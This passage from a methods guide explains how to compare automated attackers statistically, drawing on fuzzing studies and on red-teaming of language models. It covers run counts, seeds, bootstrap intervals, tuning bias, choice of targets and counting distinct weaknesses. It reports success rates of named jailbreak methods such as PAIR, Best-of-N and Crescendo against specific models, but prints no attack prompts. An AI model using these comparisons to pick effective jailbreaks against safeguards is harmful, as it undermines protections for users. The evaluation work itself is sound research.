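### Rank tests and effect sizes

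Once each attacker has several independent scores, a tester can ask how easily chance would produce the difference between the attackers. Klees and colleagues recommend the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores and so doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. Crash counts often don't follow one.

Suppose attackers A and B each make four runs over a set of 20 goals, and each learns as it goes. A achieves 9, 12, 15 and 20 goals, and B achieves 7, 8, 10 and 11. The test compares every run of A with every run of B, which makes 16 pairs. A's score of 9 beats two of B's scores, and each of A's other scores beats all four, so A wins 14 of the 16.

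If the attackers were equally good, every division of these eight scores into two groups of four would be equally likely. There are 70 such divisions, and eight of them are at least as lopsided as the real one, counting those that favour B. The p-value is therefore 8/70, or 0.11. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't.

The p-value doesn't tell a tester how big the difference is. For that, researchers often use the Vargha–Delaney effect size:

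$$\hat A_{12}=\frac{\text{pairs that A wins}+\tfrac12\,(\text{tied pairs})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This statistic estimates the chance that a randomly chosen run of A beats a randomly chosen run of B, so 0.5 means no difference. In the example it is 14/16, or 0.875, which suggests that A is much stronger, but eight runs are too few to rule out luck.

With very few runs, the rank test can't give a significant result at all. The strongest possible result is that every run of A beats every run of B. With $n$ runs each, the two-sided p-value is then

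$$p_{\min}=2\Big/\binom{2n}{n}$$

because only two divisions separate the attackers completely, one in each direction.

| Runs per attacker | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

Schloegel and colleagues give the example of two fuzzers, each run three times. One reaches 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 units of code, and the other 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The gap is too large to put down to luck, but with so few runs it can't be significant under the rank test, which ignores the size of the gap. It would be significant under a t-test, which takes the size into account, but that test assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and three scores are too few to check. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

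Of the fuzzing papers reviewed, 15% used the Mann–Whitney test with five or fewer runs. With so few runs, the test can detect only very clear differences, if any. Only 10% of the papers reported the Vargha–Delaney effect size, and 88% used no statistical measure of effect size.

Ten runs can give a different ranking from 30. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) compared the fuzzer AFL and several variants on 42 programs with one known bug each. After ten runs per program, AFL and a variant called FairFuzz were clearly ahead of AFLFast. After 30, the three were level. Paaßen and colleagues advise testers with limited computing power to increase the number of runs before increasing their length.

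When each run either succeeds or fails, as in Erdem's study, Paaßen and colleagues use Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts of successes and failures. The test would easily confirm that 85 successes out of 100 are better than 25. But no test can correct for a fault that affects one attacker throughout. Overload at Anthropic's servers cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, the same number that failed, so its score of 61 may reflect the state of the servers more than the skill of the model. Erdem also found that Claude had run at a temperature of 1.0 by mistake, while the other models ran at 0.3.

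Some researchers who test AI attackers now make three runs to check that their results are stable. The pipeline in *AMT-X* (2026) attempted the same 42 attacks in each run and fully succeeded in 28 (66.7%), 29 (69.0%) and 33 (78.6%). *AMT-X* reports all three totals, but takes its breakdowns by model and technique from the best run, without checking whether those patterns held in the other two.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) runs six experiments three times each. The standard deviation of the success rate, a measure of how widely the runs spread, ranged from 0 to 11.5 points. Three runs are too few to measure it well, so the observed value of 0 doesn't show that the attack always does equally well. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one observed in three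 runs. With ten runs, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times.

### Two studies that disagree about random seeds

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether random seeds matter. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-4o-mini with an attacker built on Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it reaches and returns to them to explore further. The study compared two rules for deciding whether a situation is new. One uses only the names of the tools the agent has used, while the other also uses the tools' inputs and outputs and recent messages. Each version ran for 90 seconds with each of five random seeds, and a detector counted suspicious events, called findings.

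| Random seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, full detail |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Mean without seed 42 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The detailed rule's mean is more than twice as high only because of one run, seed 42, which had 16 findings. Without that seed, both versions average exactly 1.75 findings. The effect size for all ten runs is 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The number of findings is also a weak measure of success, because 70% to 90% of them were false alarms.

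Five runs can't show whether the choice of rule matters, so they don't support Bhatt and colleagues' conclusion that the seed matters more. It may also be wrong to discard the run with 16 findings. If the detailed rule occasionally leads to many weaknesses, a company might value it for that, but it would take many more runs to find out how often this happens.

The researchers also suggest that the average stabilizes after three or four seeds, but warn that they tried only one order. In that order, the running average for the detailed rule goes 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3, 4.6. In the reverse order, it goes 2, 3, 2.3, 1.8, 4.6. A tester who stopped after four runs in the reverse order would have thought the average was stable at about 2, but the fifth run more than doubles it.

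Most of the study's other experiments used only seed 42. In one of them, the attacker's findings fell from 16 to 1 when the researchers gave it bonus points for promising behaviour. They treat this as strong evidence that the bonus does harm. But the other four seeds produced 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings without the bonus, so the 16 was unusually high and a result of 1 is ordinary.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found much steadier rankings. They tested four attacks, including PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N, with five random seeds against five open models. They mainly wanted to know how reliably an attack works, so they counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rated it harmful every time they asked. When they asked ten times instead of once, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%. PAIR still ranked above TAP, and TAP above Best-of-N.

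The fall comes from randomness in the judge. A judge with a 90% chance of calling a borderline response harmful will give that verdict ten times in a row only 35% of the time. At a judge temperature of zero, the verdicts never changed, so asking ten times gave the same rate as asking once. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. The paper's introduction describes the effect as an increase, but its detailed results show a fall. Falls this unequal could reverse a close ranking, so a comparison should fix the judge's temperature and report it.

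Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the attacker's random seed usually moved the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. The largest change was 50 points, for Best-of-N with the larger of two judges. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They conclude that researchers who only want to rank attacks don't need to report the seed, but those who want an accurate success rate should average over at least three seeds.

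That advice is based on a very small test. The main text describes a test set of ten prompts, so a single changed outcome moves a rate by ten points, but an appendix gives 1,000 prompts and 5,000 combinations of prompt and seed. Most of the published rates and differences are multiples of two points, which fits ten prompts and five seeds better. If the researchers calculated their intervals from 5,000 results when they had only 50, the intervals are ten times too narrow. Ten prompts also give little reason to expect the same ranking on other prompts, however many seeds the researchers use.

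The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Bhatt and colleagues compared two versions of one algorithm by counting rare events in short searches. One discovery can lead to many similar ones, and the count has no upper limit, so a single run can dominate the average. Monteuuis and colleagues compared attacks that work very differently, using success rates that can't exceed 100%. They averaged those rates over separate searches, and Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 variations of each prompt. Chance has less effect on the results of such a test, and the gaps between attacks were larger than the variation that remained. Variation between runs matters most when the attackers are similar, which is also when testers most need a careful comparison.

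Using the same seed also doesn't remove all the variation between runs. In another experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, three simple agents with the same seed had seven, zero and zero findings. The seed fixed the attacker's random choices, but probably not those of the target, which ran at a temperature of 0.7. Even at temperature zero, a target's answers can vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models at that setting, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in 98.5% of comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 58.5%. A tester therefore shouldn't analyse the runs of attackers A and B as matched pairs just because they used the same seed.

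### A design for comparing two attackers

Matching by goal is sound, however, and it makes a comparison more precise at no extra cost. Suppose the company had tested A and B on separate sets of 100 goals, and that both succeed about half the time. The 95% interval for the difference, which would contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated tests, extends this far either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}\approx 0.14$$

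With a margin of error of 14 percentage points, A's measured lead of eight points would be compatible with anything from a six-point deficit to a 22-point lead.

Because A and B in fact attacked the same goals, the company can compare them goal by goal. The 45 goals that both achieved and the 29 that neither achieved don't favour either attacker. Only the 26 goals on which they differed do, and they split 17 to 9. The standard error of the difference is

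$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17+0.09-0.08^2}{100}}\approx 0.050$$

so the interval runs from two points behind to 18 points ahead. Pairing has cut the uncertainty from 14 points to about ten, but B could still be the better attacker. A fair coin tossed 26 times would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 9 about 17% of the time.

Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for the difference to be significant when the models get separate questions and answer each one once. Either pairing the questions or averaging over many answers reduces this threshold to eight points, and doing both reduces it to between two and four. Wang's data all come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the gain for attacks could be larger or smaller.

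For attackers A and B, a practical design looks like this:

1. Before the test, fix the goals, budget, judge and number of runs.
2. Run both attackers several times on every goal, alternating between them so that an outage or a model update affects both.
3. For each goal, subtract B's share of successful runs from A's, and average the differences over all goals.
4. Draw 100 goals at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the results for each goal together, and calculate the average difference again.
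5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval for A's lead.

The random redrawing in the last two steps is called a bootstrap. It uses the variation within the data to imitate repeating the whole experiment with new goals. When an attacker starts afresh on each goal, redrawing the goals also accounts for random variation between runs, because each goal's result already includes it. The tester has to redraw whole runs too if the attacker learns across goals. If the company cares only about these 100 goals, it should keep them fixed and redraw only the runs.

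*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) shows how to resample both attack searches and test items. The researchers ran three kinds of attacker with several random seeds, and each search produced one best attack. They then tried these attacks on 60 new items under different defences. In each of 10,000 draws, they randomly picked items, as well as searches within each kind of attacker, and compared the defences on the same items. Every draw used the same three kinds of attacker, so the intervals don't cover how a fourth kind would do.

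A bootstrap can't make up for having very few runs. Redrawing three runs understates the standard error from differences between runs by about 18%, and redrawing five understates it by about 11%. A bootstrap also can't produce a rare result that never occurred in the test. If Bhatt and colleagues had left out seed 42, redrawing their other runs could not have produced one with 16 findings.

Comparing many attackers raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Five attackers make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A common remedy is Holm's method, in which the tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its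 threshold. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, only 0.004 passes, because 0.02 is above the second threshold of 0.017.

This also raises the number of runs required for a rank test. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005, which takes at least six runs per attacker. When Paaßen and colleagues tried stricter thresholds on their fuzzers, the ranking changed most among AFL, AFLFast and FairFuzz, which performed similarly.

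### When more goals help more than more runs

A company with a fixed budget has to choose between testing new goals and repeating old ones. Suppose it tests $N$ goals $R$ times each with both attackers. The variance of the measured lead is roughly

$$\frac{D}{N}+\frac{P}{NR}+\frac{T}{R}$$

Here $D$ is how much A's true advantage varies from goal to goal, $P$ is the luck within individual goals, and $T$ is the luck that affects a whole run. $T$ is zero if both attackers start afresh on each goal. Adding goals reduces the effect of $D$ and $P$, and adding runs reduces the effect of $P$ and $T$.

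Each figure in the table is the distance from the measured lead to either end of its 95% interval. The values $D=0.05$ and $P=0.20$ are invented, but their sum is close to the variance in the test of A and B. The last column adds random variation between runs, with a standard deviation of five points for each attacker, so $T=0.005$.

| Design (invented) | Fresh start on each goal | Learning across goals |
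|---|---|---|
| 100 goals, once each | 9.8 points | 17.0 points |
| 500 goals, once each | 4.4 points | 14.5 points |
| 100 goals, five times each | 5.9 points | 8.5 points |

For attackers that start afresh on each goal, testing 500 goals once is better than testing 100 goals five times, although both designs take 500 runs per attacker. Even unlimited runs on the 100 goals would only match the 4.4 points from testing 500 goals once. For attackers that learn across goals, testing 100 goals five times is better, because chance variation in a single run through 500 goals affects the results on all of them.

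The same reasoning shows how large a test the company needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of size $\Delta$ between attackers that start afresh, it needs about

$$N\approx\frac{7.85\,(D+P/R)}{\Delta^2}$$

goals. If A's true lead is eight points, that is about 310 goals tested once, or about 110 goals tested five times. The larger set takes fewer runs in total, but someone has to write and check 200 more goals, which may cost more than the runs. Repetition is also the better choice when the company cares only about a particular list of goals, or when it wants to know how reliably each attack works.

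Small improvements take far more data to detect than large ones. In the results from Bjarnason and colleagues, a typical standard deviation between runs over the same 500 tasks is 1.5 points. With that much variation, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, and about 36 for a gain of one point. With only 100 similar tasks, detecting the two-point gain would take about 45 runs of each agent.

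Many tests of attacks are too small for such fine distinctions. Beyer and colleagues note that common collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the 95% interval for a single attacker's rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues call for larger collections but also defend small ones, because they let researchers with little computing power try out ideas quickly. Fifty goals are enough to show that an attacker with a 90% success rate is better than one with a 40% rate, but not to rank two attackers whose rates are eight percentage points apart.

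## Starting inputs, tuning and the choice of targets

Repeating a test averages out luck, but it can't correct for a choice that stays the same in every run. If a tester gives both attackers the same unusual starting material in all 30 runs, the result is a precise estimate of how the two compare when they start from that material. With other material, the ranking might reverse.

### What a fuzzer starts from

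Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast from two starting inputs, an empty file and a small valid file. For nm, the valid file was a compiled program that only prints a greeting. The table gives the median number of crashing inputs after 24 hours.

| Program | AFL, empty file | AFLFast, empty file | AFL, valid file | AFLFast, valid file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 | 1,239 | 23 | 24 |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
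| cxxfilt | 540.5 | 1,400 | 572.5 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 102 | 129 |

On nm, AFLFast had a large lead over AFL with the empty starting file but none with the valid one, and AFL was ahead in the earlier 24-hour test with three sample files. On cxxfilt, the choice of starting file hardly mattered.

Klees and colleagues also ran AFL with its coverage tracking switched off. This version found no crashes in the video program FFmpeg when it started from an empty file, probably because it had no feedback to help it build a valid video. It found 5,000 when it started from a valid video, far more than AFL or AFLFast. These are counts of crashing inputs, so the gap in actual bugs may be smaller. Even so, the starting input deserves a full description, and 19 of the 32 papers in their survey said only that it was valid or not empty.

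The source of the starting inputs can matter too. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) compared four fuzzers on one program. When the starting inputs came from earlier runs of libFuzzer, a run of AFL had an 85% chance of beating a run of libFuzzer. When they came from earlier runs of AFL, the chance was below 1%. A likely reason is that a fuzzer's old inputs already cover the code it reaches easily, so it has less new coverage to add.

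*FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google service that compares fuzzers mainly by how much code they reach. The main experiment ran 11 fuzzers on 22 programs, some with sample files as starting inputs and some without. When all the sample files were removed, libFuzzer rose from eighth place to fourth and AFL fell from fifth to seventh. Some programs go no further until the input contains a particular string, and libFuzzer, unlike AFL, has a way to discover such strings. Metzman and colleagues find it useful to test without sample files because this exposes differences that good sample files hide. People who normally have sample files will care more about results with them.

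They advise against using a saturated collection of starting inputs, built up over years of fuzzing, for a first comparison. When fuzzers started from such collections, the worst reached on average 97.1% as much code as the best, compared with 85.9% in the main experiment. The collections also put AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz at a disadvantage, because those four had helped build them. But a fuzzer that does well from a saturated collection is valuable, since much real fuzzing starts from one.

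To keep the result from depending on one collection of starting inputs, a tester can vary the collection between runs. Wolff and colleagues drew a new random collection for each of 24 runs and gave all the fuzzers the same one within each run. Repeating the runs then averages over the choice of starting inputs as well as other chance variation.

### What a language-model attacker starts from

Attackers built on language models can start with prompt templates, a library of strategies, records of earlier tests, or all three. LLM-Fuzzer, for example, started with 77 templates. The scheduler in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives a language model descriptions of the target and many attacks, along with the attacks' past success rates, and has it rank the attacks by which to try first. This is a sensible way to use experience unless the past rates came from the goals in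 the test, because the attacker would then start with information about which attacks work on those goals.

The model that drives the attacker has no close equivalent in fuzzing. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks, using Qwen3-30B to write the prompts for persuasive rewording and the older, smaller Vicuna 13B for PAIR. Persuasive rewording scored much higher under the rubric judge, but nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the method rather than the model.

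The rewriting attack's results are even harder to interpret because the target itself rephrases each request, so changing the target also changes the attacker. Rewriting scored 64% against Vicuna 7B, 4% against Qwen3 8B and zero against Llama 2 7B. The lower scores may be partly because Qwen3 and Llama 2 were worse at rephrasing the requests or less willing to do it.

### As shipped or with identical materials

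There are two legitimate ways to handle these differences. A tester can run each attacker with the model, templates and settings its developer supplies to find out which attacker to use today, or give both attackers identical materials to find out which search method is better.

The answers can differ. Suppose attacker A comes with a strong model and attacker B with a weaker one, and the company tests each method with each model on the same 100 goals.

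| Goals achieved (invented) | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| A's method | 62 | 46 |
| B's method | 68 | 54 |

Agent A leads agent B by 62 goals to 54 when both run as shipped. When both use the same model, B leads by six goals in one comparison and eight in the other. If those leads held up in repeated runs, a company that needed a finished tool would choose A, while one building its own attacker would start from B's method.

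Tests of AFL and MOpt, a modified version of AFL with a new way of scheduling mutations, show the same split. By default, AFL starts with a systematic stage that can take several days, so it can use up an entire 23-hour test. MOpt can skip much of that stage. Metzman and colleagues found that MOpt was significantly better than AFL with its default settings, but no better once they switched off the stage in AFL. The first result is useful to anyone who runs AFL for a day with its default settings, but it is weak evidence that MOpt's scheduling is better.

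Methods can't always be given identical materials. Replacing CodeAttack's fixed templates, for example, would make it a different attacker. A method may also happen to suit one model, which is a reason to try several. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* used three driving models.

Attackers should also be compared on equal budgets. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an attacker for prompt injection, gives every rival the same total computation as AutoPI's own full run, including one-time training. This is fairer than giving each attacker the same number of attempts, although a budget based on the new attacker's needs may still favor it. A second test partly addresses this concern by letting each attacker make as many attempts as time and computation allowed.

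Testers should also check that supposedly identical materials really are identical. Schloegel and colleagues examined the published files for PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in more than one language. For one target, PolyFuzz had 58 starting files and its competitor Atheris had 39. When they measured both sets with PolyFuzz, the PolyFuzz set covered 814 units of code before fuzzing began, and the Atheris set covered 218. PolyFuzz's creators replied that all the fuzzers had used the same files in the original test, but they had not kept those files. Of the 150 papers in the survey, 5% gave fuzzers different starting inputs, and another 30% did not make clear whether the inputs were the same.

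Standardising a setting can also hide a fault. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of responses because measured success rates fell as responses grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues object that extra text should rarely make a harmful answer harmless, and suspect that the judge's error rates vary with length. If so, fixing the length makes the results consistent but does not correct the judge's errors.

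### Tuning on the test goals

Developers usually try many versions of a new attacker and report the best. If they choose it on the same goals they use for the final comparison, luck inflates its score. Suppose ten versions of A would each achieve 54% of goals in the long run, exactly as many as B. On 100 goals, each version's score has a standard deviation of about five points. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the winning version is

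$$54+1.54\times5.0\approx 62$$

Selection alone has produced A's score from the original invented test. In practice, the versions would tend to succeed and fail on many of the same goals, so their scores would differ less. If luck within goals made up a third of the variance, the gain would be four or five points instead of eight. Running the winning version again on the same goals would reveal this kind of luck, but not whether the developers had fitted the attacker to those goals, for example by adding a template that suits three of them.

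Tuning can also bring real improvements, which bias the comparison in a different way if only one attacker is tuned. The method in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* uses the success rates of individual attacks to improve the attacking model's instructions. If a team did this only for its own attacker, the results would reflect differences in tuning effort as well as in method. Such differences in effort are hard for outsiders to detect. Schloegel and colleagues could check whether fuzzers had equal computing time, but not how many hours people had spent adjusting each one.

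The tester should divide the goals into two sets before tuning begins. The tester tunes both attackers on one set, with the same number of trial versions and the same amount of computation, then freezes them and tests them once on the other set. Near-duplicate goals have to stay in the same set, or the attackers will be tested on goals almost identical to those used for tuning. Some target models should also be held out of tuning, since an attacker tuned against one model may depend on that model's quirks.

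*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* applies part of this design to a comparison of defences. The researchers ran a separate search for attacks against each defence, since a defence might otherwise have looked strong only because nobody had tried as hard to break it. Each search used 20 items that did not appear in the final test.

A whole field can overfit its tools to a shared benchmark. Wolff and colleagues report that AFL++ went through more than 100 FuzzBench experiments in two years, which led to concern that its developers were fitting it to the benchmark. Metzman and colleagues present such repeated use as a success because it exposed faults in AFL++ and led to better default settings. AFL++ may have improved in general, but its rank on programs that guided its development is no longer independent evidence.

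If a set of goals was public before a language model was trained, the model's training data may include the goals and attacks that worked on them, even if nobody intended this. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting canaries, which are unique random strings, in the test material. If a model can reproduce one, the material was probably in its training data. They also recommend adding new tasks regularly while keeping some old ones for comparison over time.

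New goals may be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that an attacker had memorised the old ones. Comparing how far each attacker's score falls is more informative. If attacker A's score drops from 62% to 40% on new goals while attacker B's drops from 54% to 50%, A probably had some advantage on the old goals that doesn't carry over.

### Competitors that weaken in re-implementation

Researchers often have to rebuild a competitor's method or adapt it to their own software. They may also use an outdated copy. Any of these can make the version they test weaker than the original.

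The FuzzJIT paper reported that its fuzzer for the JavaScript engines inside web browsers covered more code than an existing fuzzer, Fuzzilli, on all three engines tested. When Schloegel and colleagues tried to replicate this result, they found that FuzzJIT covered less code than Fuzzilli on all three.

| Engine | Reported change in coverage | Change in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScriptCore | +33% | −2% |
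| V8 | +21% | −3% |
| SpiderMonkey | +16% | −12% |

They couldn't establish the cause, but their best guess is that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, while FuzzJIT was built on a newer one.

The second case is DARWIN, which uses an evolutionary method to adapt its choice of mutations. The original paper reported that DARWIN had the highest coverage on 15 of 19 programs. In the replication, it came first on nine of 18, and its lead was statistically significant on only four of those. MOpt, one of the competitors, did much worse in the original paper than in the replication, possibly because the version adapted for that paper could use only some of its mutations.

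Schloegel and colleagues then replaced DARWIN's evolutionary method with random choices that changed at regular intervals, and found no significant difference. DARWIN still ranked above AFL and MOpt overall, so it may well be a better fuzzer, but the evidence doesn't show that evolution is the reason. The most informative comparison for a new attacker is often with a version of it that lacks its main idea.

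*Jailbreak Foundry* provides a larger check for attacks on language models. Its system of AI agents rebuilt 30 published attacks, eight of them from the text of the paper alone, and tested each under conditions as close as possible to the original. The success rates ranged from 16 percentage points below the published ones to 20 points above. The average difference was 0.26 points because the highs and lows cancelled out, but the typical difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

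The near-zero average is less reassuring than it looks because the system tried to fix rebuilt attacks that were too weak but not those that were too strong. If an attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, the system attempted a repair and kept it if the rate didn't fall. The spread is more useful to a tester. If A runs on its developer's code and B is a re-implementation, a gap of five or six points could come from the re-implementation alone.

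### Choosing targets

AFLFast's creators found crashes in three programs from binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled software. Klees and colleagues tested the same three programs, also starting from an empty file, and confirmed that AFLFast was significantly better than AFL on all of them. They then added two image and video programs from other fuzzing papers, gif2png and FFmpeg, and found no significant difference on either. This doesn't prove that the fuzzers are equal on such programs, but it weakens the claim that AFLFast is better in general. Readers could not have learned this from the original results.

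Even a fairly large set of targets can give an unstable ranking. Paaßen and colleagues drew random subsets from their 42 programs and ranked the fuzzers on each. AFL++ ranked above FairFuzz on the full set but below it on some subsets of 35 programs.

Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. Wolff and colleagues note that in one FuzzBench experiment with 11 fuzzers and 23 programs, most fuzzers had an average rank close to 5.5, which made them look about equally good. But individual programs often had clear winners.

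An attack can also have the best average score and still lose on most of the targets. These are three of the attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested, scored by the rubric judge on 50 goals per target.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording | 22% | 100% | 36% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 30% | 32% | 50% | 37.3% |
| Rewriting | 0% | 64% | 4% | 22.7% |

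Persuasive rewording has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from Vicuna. DeepInception did better on the other two targets, though only by four and seven goals, which could be chance. The safest conclusion is that persuasive rewording is much stronger against Vicuna and that the other results are unclear. The reversal is sharper between rewriting and DeepInception. Rewriting was 32 points ahead on Vicuna but 30 and 46 points behind on the other two. Budgets differed between attacks, but each attack had the same budget on every target, so budgets alone can't explain why the order changed.

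A comparison should give the result for each target alongside any average. The sample size for a claim about targets in general is the number of targets. Adding thousands of goals would make the results for Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 more precise, but the tester would still have results for only three models.

### Targets that are too weak or too strong

If a target is so weak that every attacker succeeds, or so strong that none does, the test can't distinguish good attackers from bad ones. Statisticians call these ceiling and floor effects. In the invented figures below, attacker A is always twice as likely as attacker B to succeed on a single attempt, and each makes 50 independent attempts per goal.

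| Target (invented) | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | A, 50 attempts | B, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Medium | 2% | 1% | 63.6% | 39.5% |
| Strong | 0.02% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With 100 goals, the difference between A and B would be clear only against the medium target. Against the strong target, A would average 1 success and B 0.5.

Some fuzzing benchmarks are now too easy to show which fuzzer would find hard bugs, although they can still show which is faster on easy ones. Paaßen and colleagues rejected LAVA-M, a set of four programs with artificial bugs of a single type, partly because newer fuzzers find every bug in it. They also rejected a Google test suite because existing fuzzers find most of its bugs within seconds or minutes.

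A lenient judge can create a ceiling too. Four of the attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested against Vicuna had success rates between 96% and 100% under keyword matching, but between 6% and 64% under the rubric judge. At the other extreme, three attacks scored zero against Llama 2 under the rubric judge but between 44% and 64% against Vicuna. An attack with no successes on 50 goals could still have a true success rate as high as about 6%, so the three zeros don't show that the attacks are equally weak.

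A short pilot test can identify targets of medium difficulty. The tester should run it with an attacker other than A or B, such as a program that repeats the plain request, because picking targets after seeing how A and B perform is another form of tuning. If the target that matters is so strong that success rates are near zero, a larger budget or easier goals may raise them.

Weakening the target can also produce more successful attacks, but the results then apply only to the weakened target. The paper on MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for excessive memory use, reported crashes in one program without mentioning that the program's memory limit had been lowered. Schloegel and colleagues found those crashes only when they lowered the limit too. Similarly, an attacker that succeeds when a model's safeguards are off may fail when they are on.

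### Targets that change during a test

FuzzBench fixes the exact version of every program and fuzzer, so anyone can rebuild an old experiment. A tester who reaches a language model through a company's servers can't fix the model's version, and the company may update the model or add a filter partway through the experiment. Alternating runs of A and B spreads the effect of such a change over both attackers but doesn't reveal that anything changed.

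To detect a change in the target, the tester can save 20 attacks that each work about half the time and send each one ten times a day. With 200 results a day, chance typically moves the daily success rate by about 3.5 points, so a sudden fall from 50% to 30% would stand out clearly. The tester can then analyse the runs before and after the change separately.

Testers sometimes cause the target to change during a comparison. If they report A's successes to the developer immediately and the developer fixes the flaws, B faces a stronger target. When a flaw is too serious to leave open until both attackers have finished, the testers can run both on a saved copy of the old version, if one exists, or restart the comparison on the new version.

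## Counting distinct weaknesses and using coverage as a substitute

A developer who wants to fix a target needs to know how many separate flaws allowed an attacker's successes, and the attack success rate doesn't show this. Fuzzing researchers have the same problem with crashes, but they can sometimes check their count afterwards by looking at how programmers repaired the program.

### Nine bugs behind 57,142 crashes

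Fuzzers usually try to discard duplicate crashes as they go. AFL counts a crash as unique if the input took a branch that no earlier crashing input had taken, or missed one that all of them had taken. This rule can count one bug many times, because a program may reach the same faulty line by many routes.

Klees and colleagues measured the effect on cxxfilt, a small program that makes the names in compiled C++ code readable. AFL and AFLFast had produced 57,142 supposedly unique crashing inputs. The researchers built 812 versions of cxxfilt later than the one tested and ran every input on each. They treated two inputs as the same bug if the same fix stopped both from crashing. Because a change can stop a crash without fixing the bug, they also added software that reports memory errors even when nothing crashes. They checked each fix by hand and split up one update that contained five separate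 fixes.

Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs. Three of the nine bugs produced 98% of the inputs, while the rarest produced only two inputs. Every run found the three common bugs and no run found all nine, so a run's crash count mostly showed how often it had hit the same three. Counting bugs also made AFLFast's advantage less clear. Its lead in crashes was far too large to be luck ($p \approx 10^{-10}$), but its lead in bugs was small ($p = 0.066$).

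Another common way to remove duplicates is the stack hash. It records which functions the program was in the middle of running when it crashed, and treats crashes with the same list as one bug. Using the three most recent functions, Klees and colleagues got 595 hashes for the nine bugs, still about 66 times the true number. Stack hashes can also merge different bugs, and about 16% of these hashes came from crashes with more than one cause. Both inputs for the rarest bug had hashes that other bugs shared, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of that bug.

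Duplicates can reverse a ranking. When Schloegel and colleagues traced crashes in three programs to their causes, MemLock had many more "unique" crashes than AFL but had found three bugs to AFL's four. MemLock favours inputs that make functions call each other more and more deeply, which may create many routes to one fault. Public records can contain duplicates too. Six of the CVE numbers (official identifiers for security flaws) that MemLock's creators reported referred to a single bug.

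### What counts as one weakness in a language model

A language model has no history of small repairs that a tester can replay, so the tester has to choose another rule for grouping successful attacks. There are at least four candidates.

The easiest rule to apply is to count successful attacks as the same weakness if they achieve the same goal, and the usual attack success rate already relies on it. This can miscount weaknesses, because one flaw may let an attacker achieve 40 goals and two unrelated flaws may lead to the same goal.

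One way to count distinct weaknesses is to group attacks by strategy. A person or a model gives each attack a label, such as role play or false authority. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) automatically matched each successful attack to the nearest of seven strategy descriptions, so an attack that combined several strategies still got one label. The labels are also broad, and a model may resist one kind of role-play story but not another.

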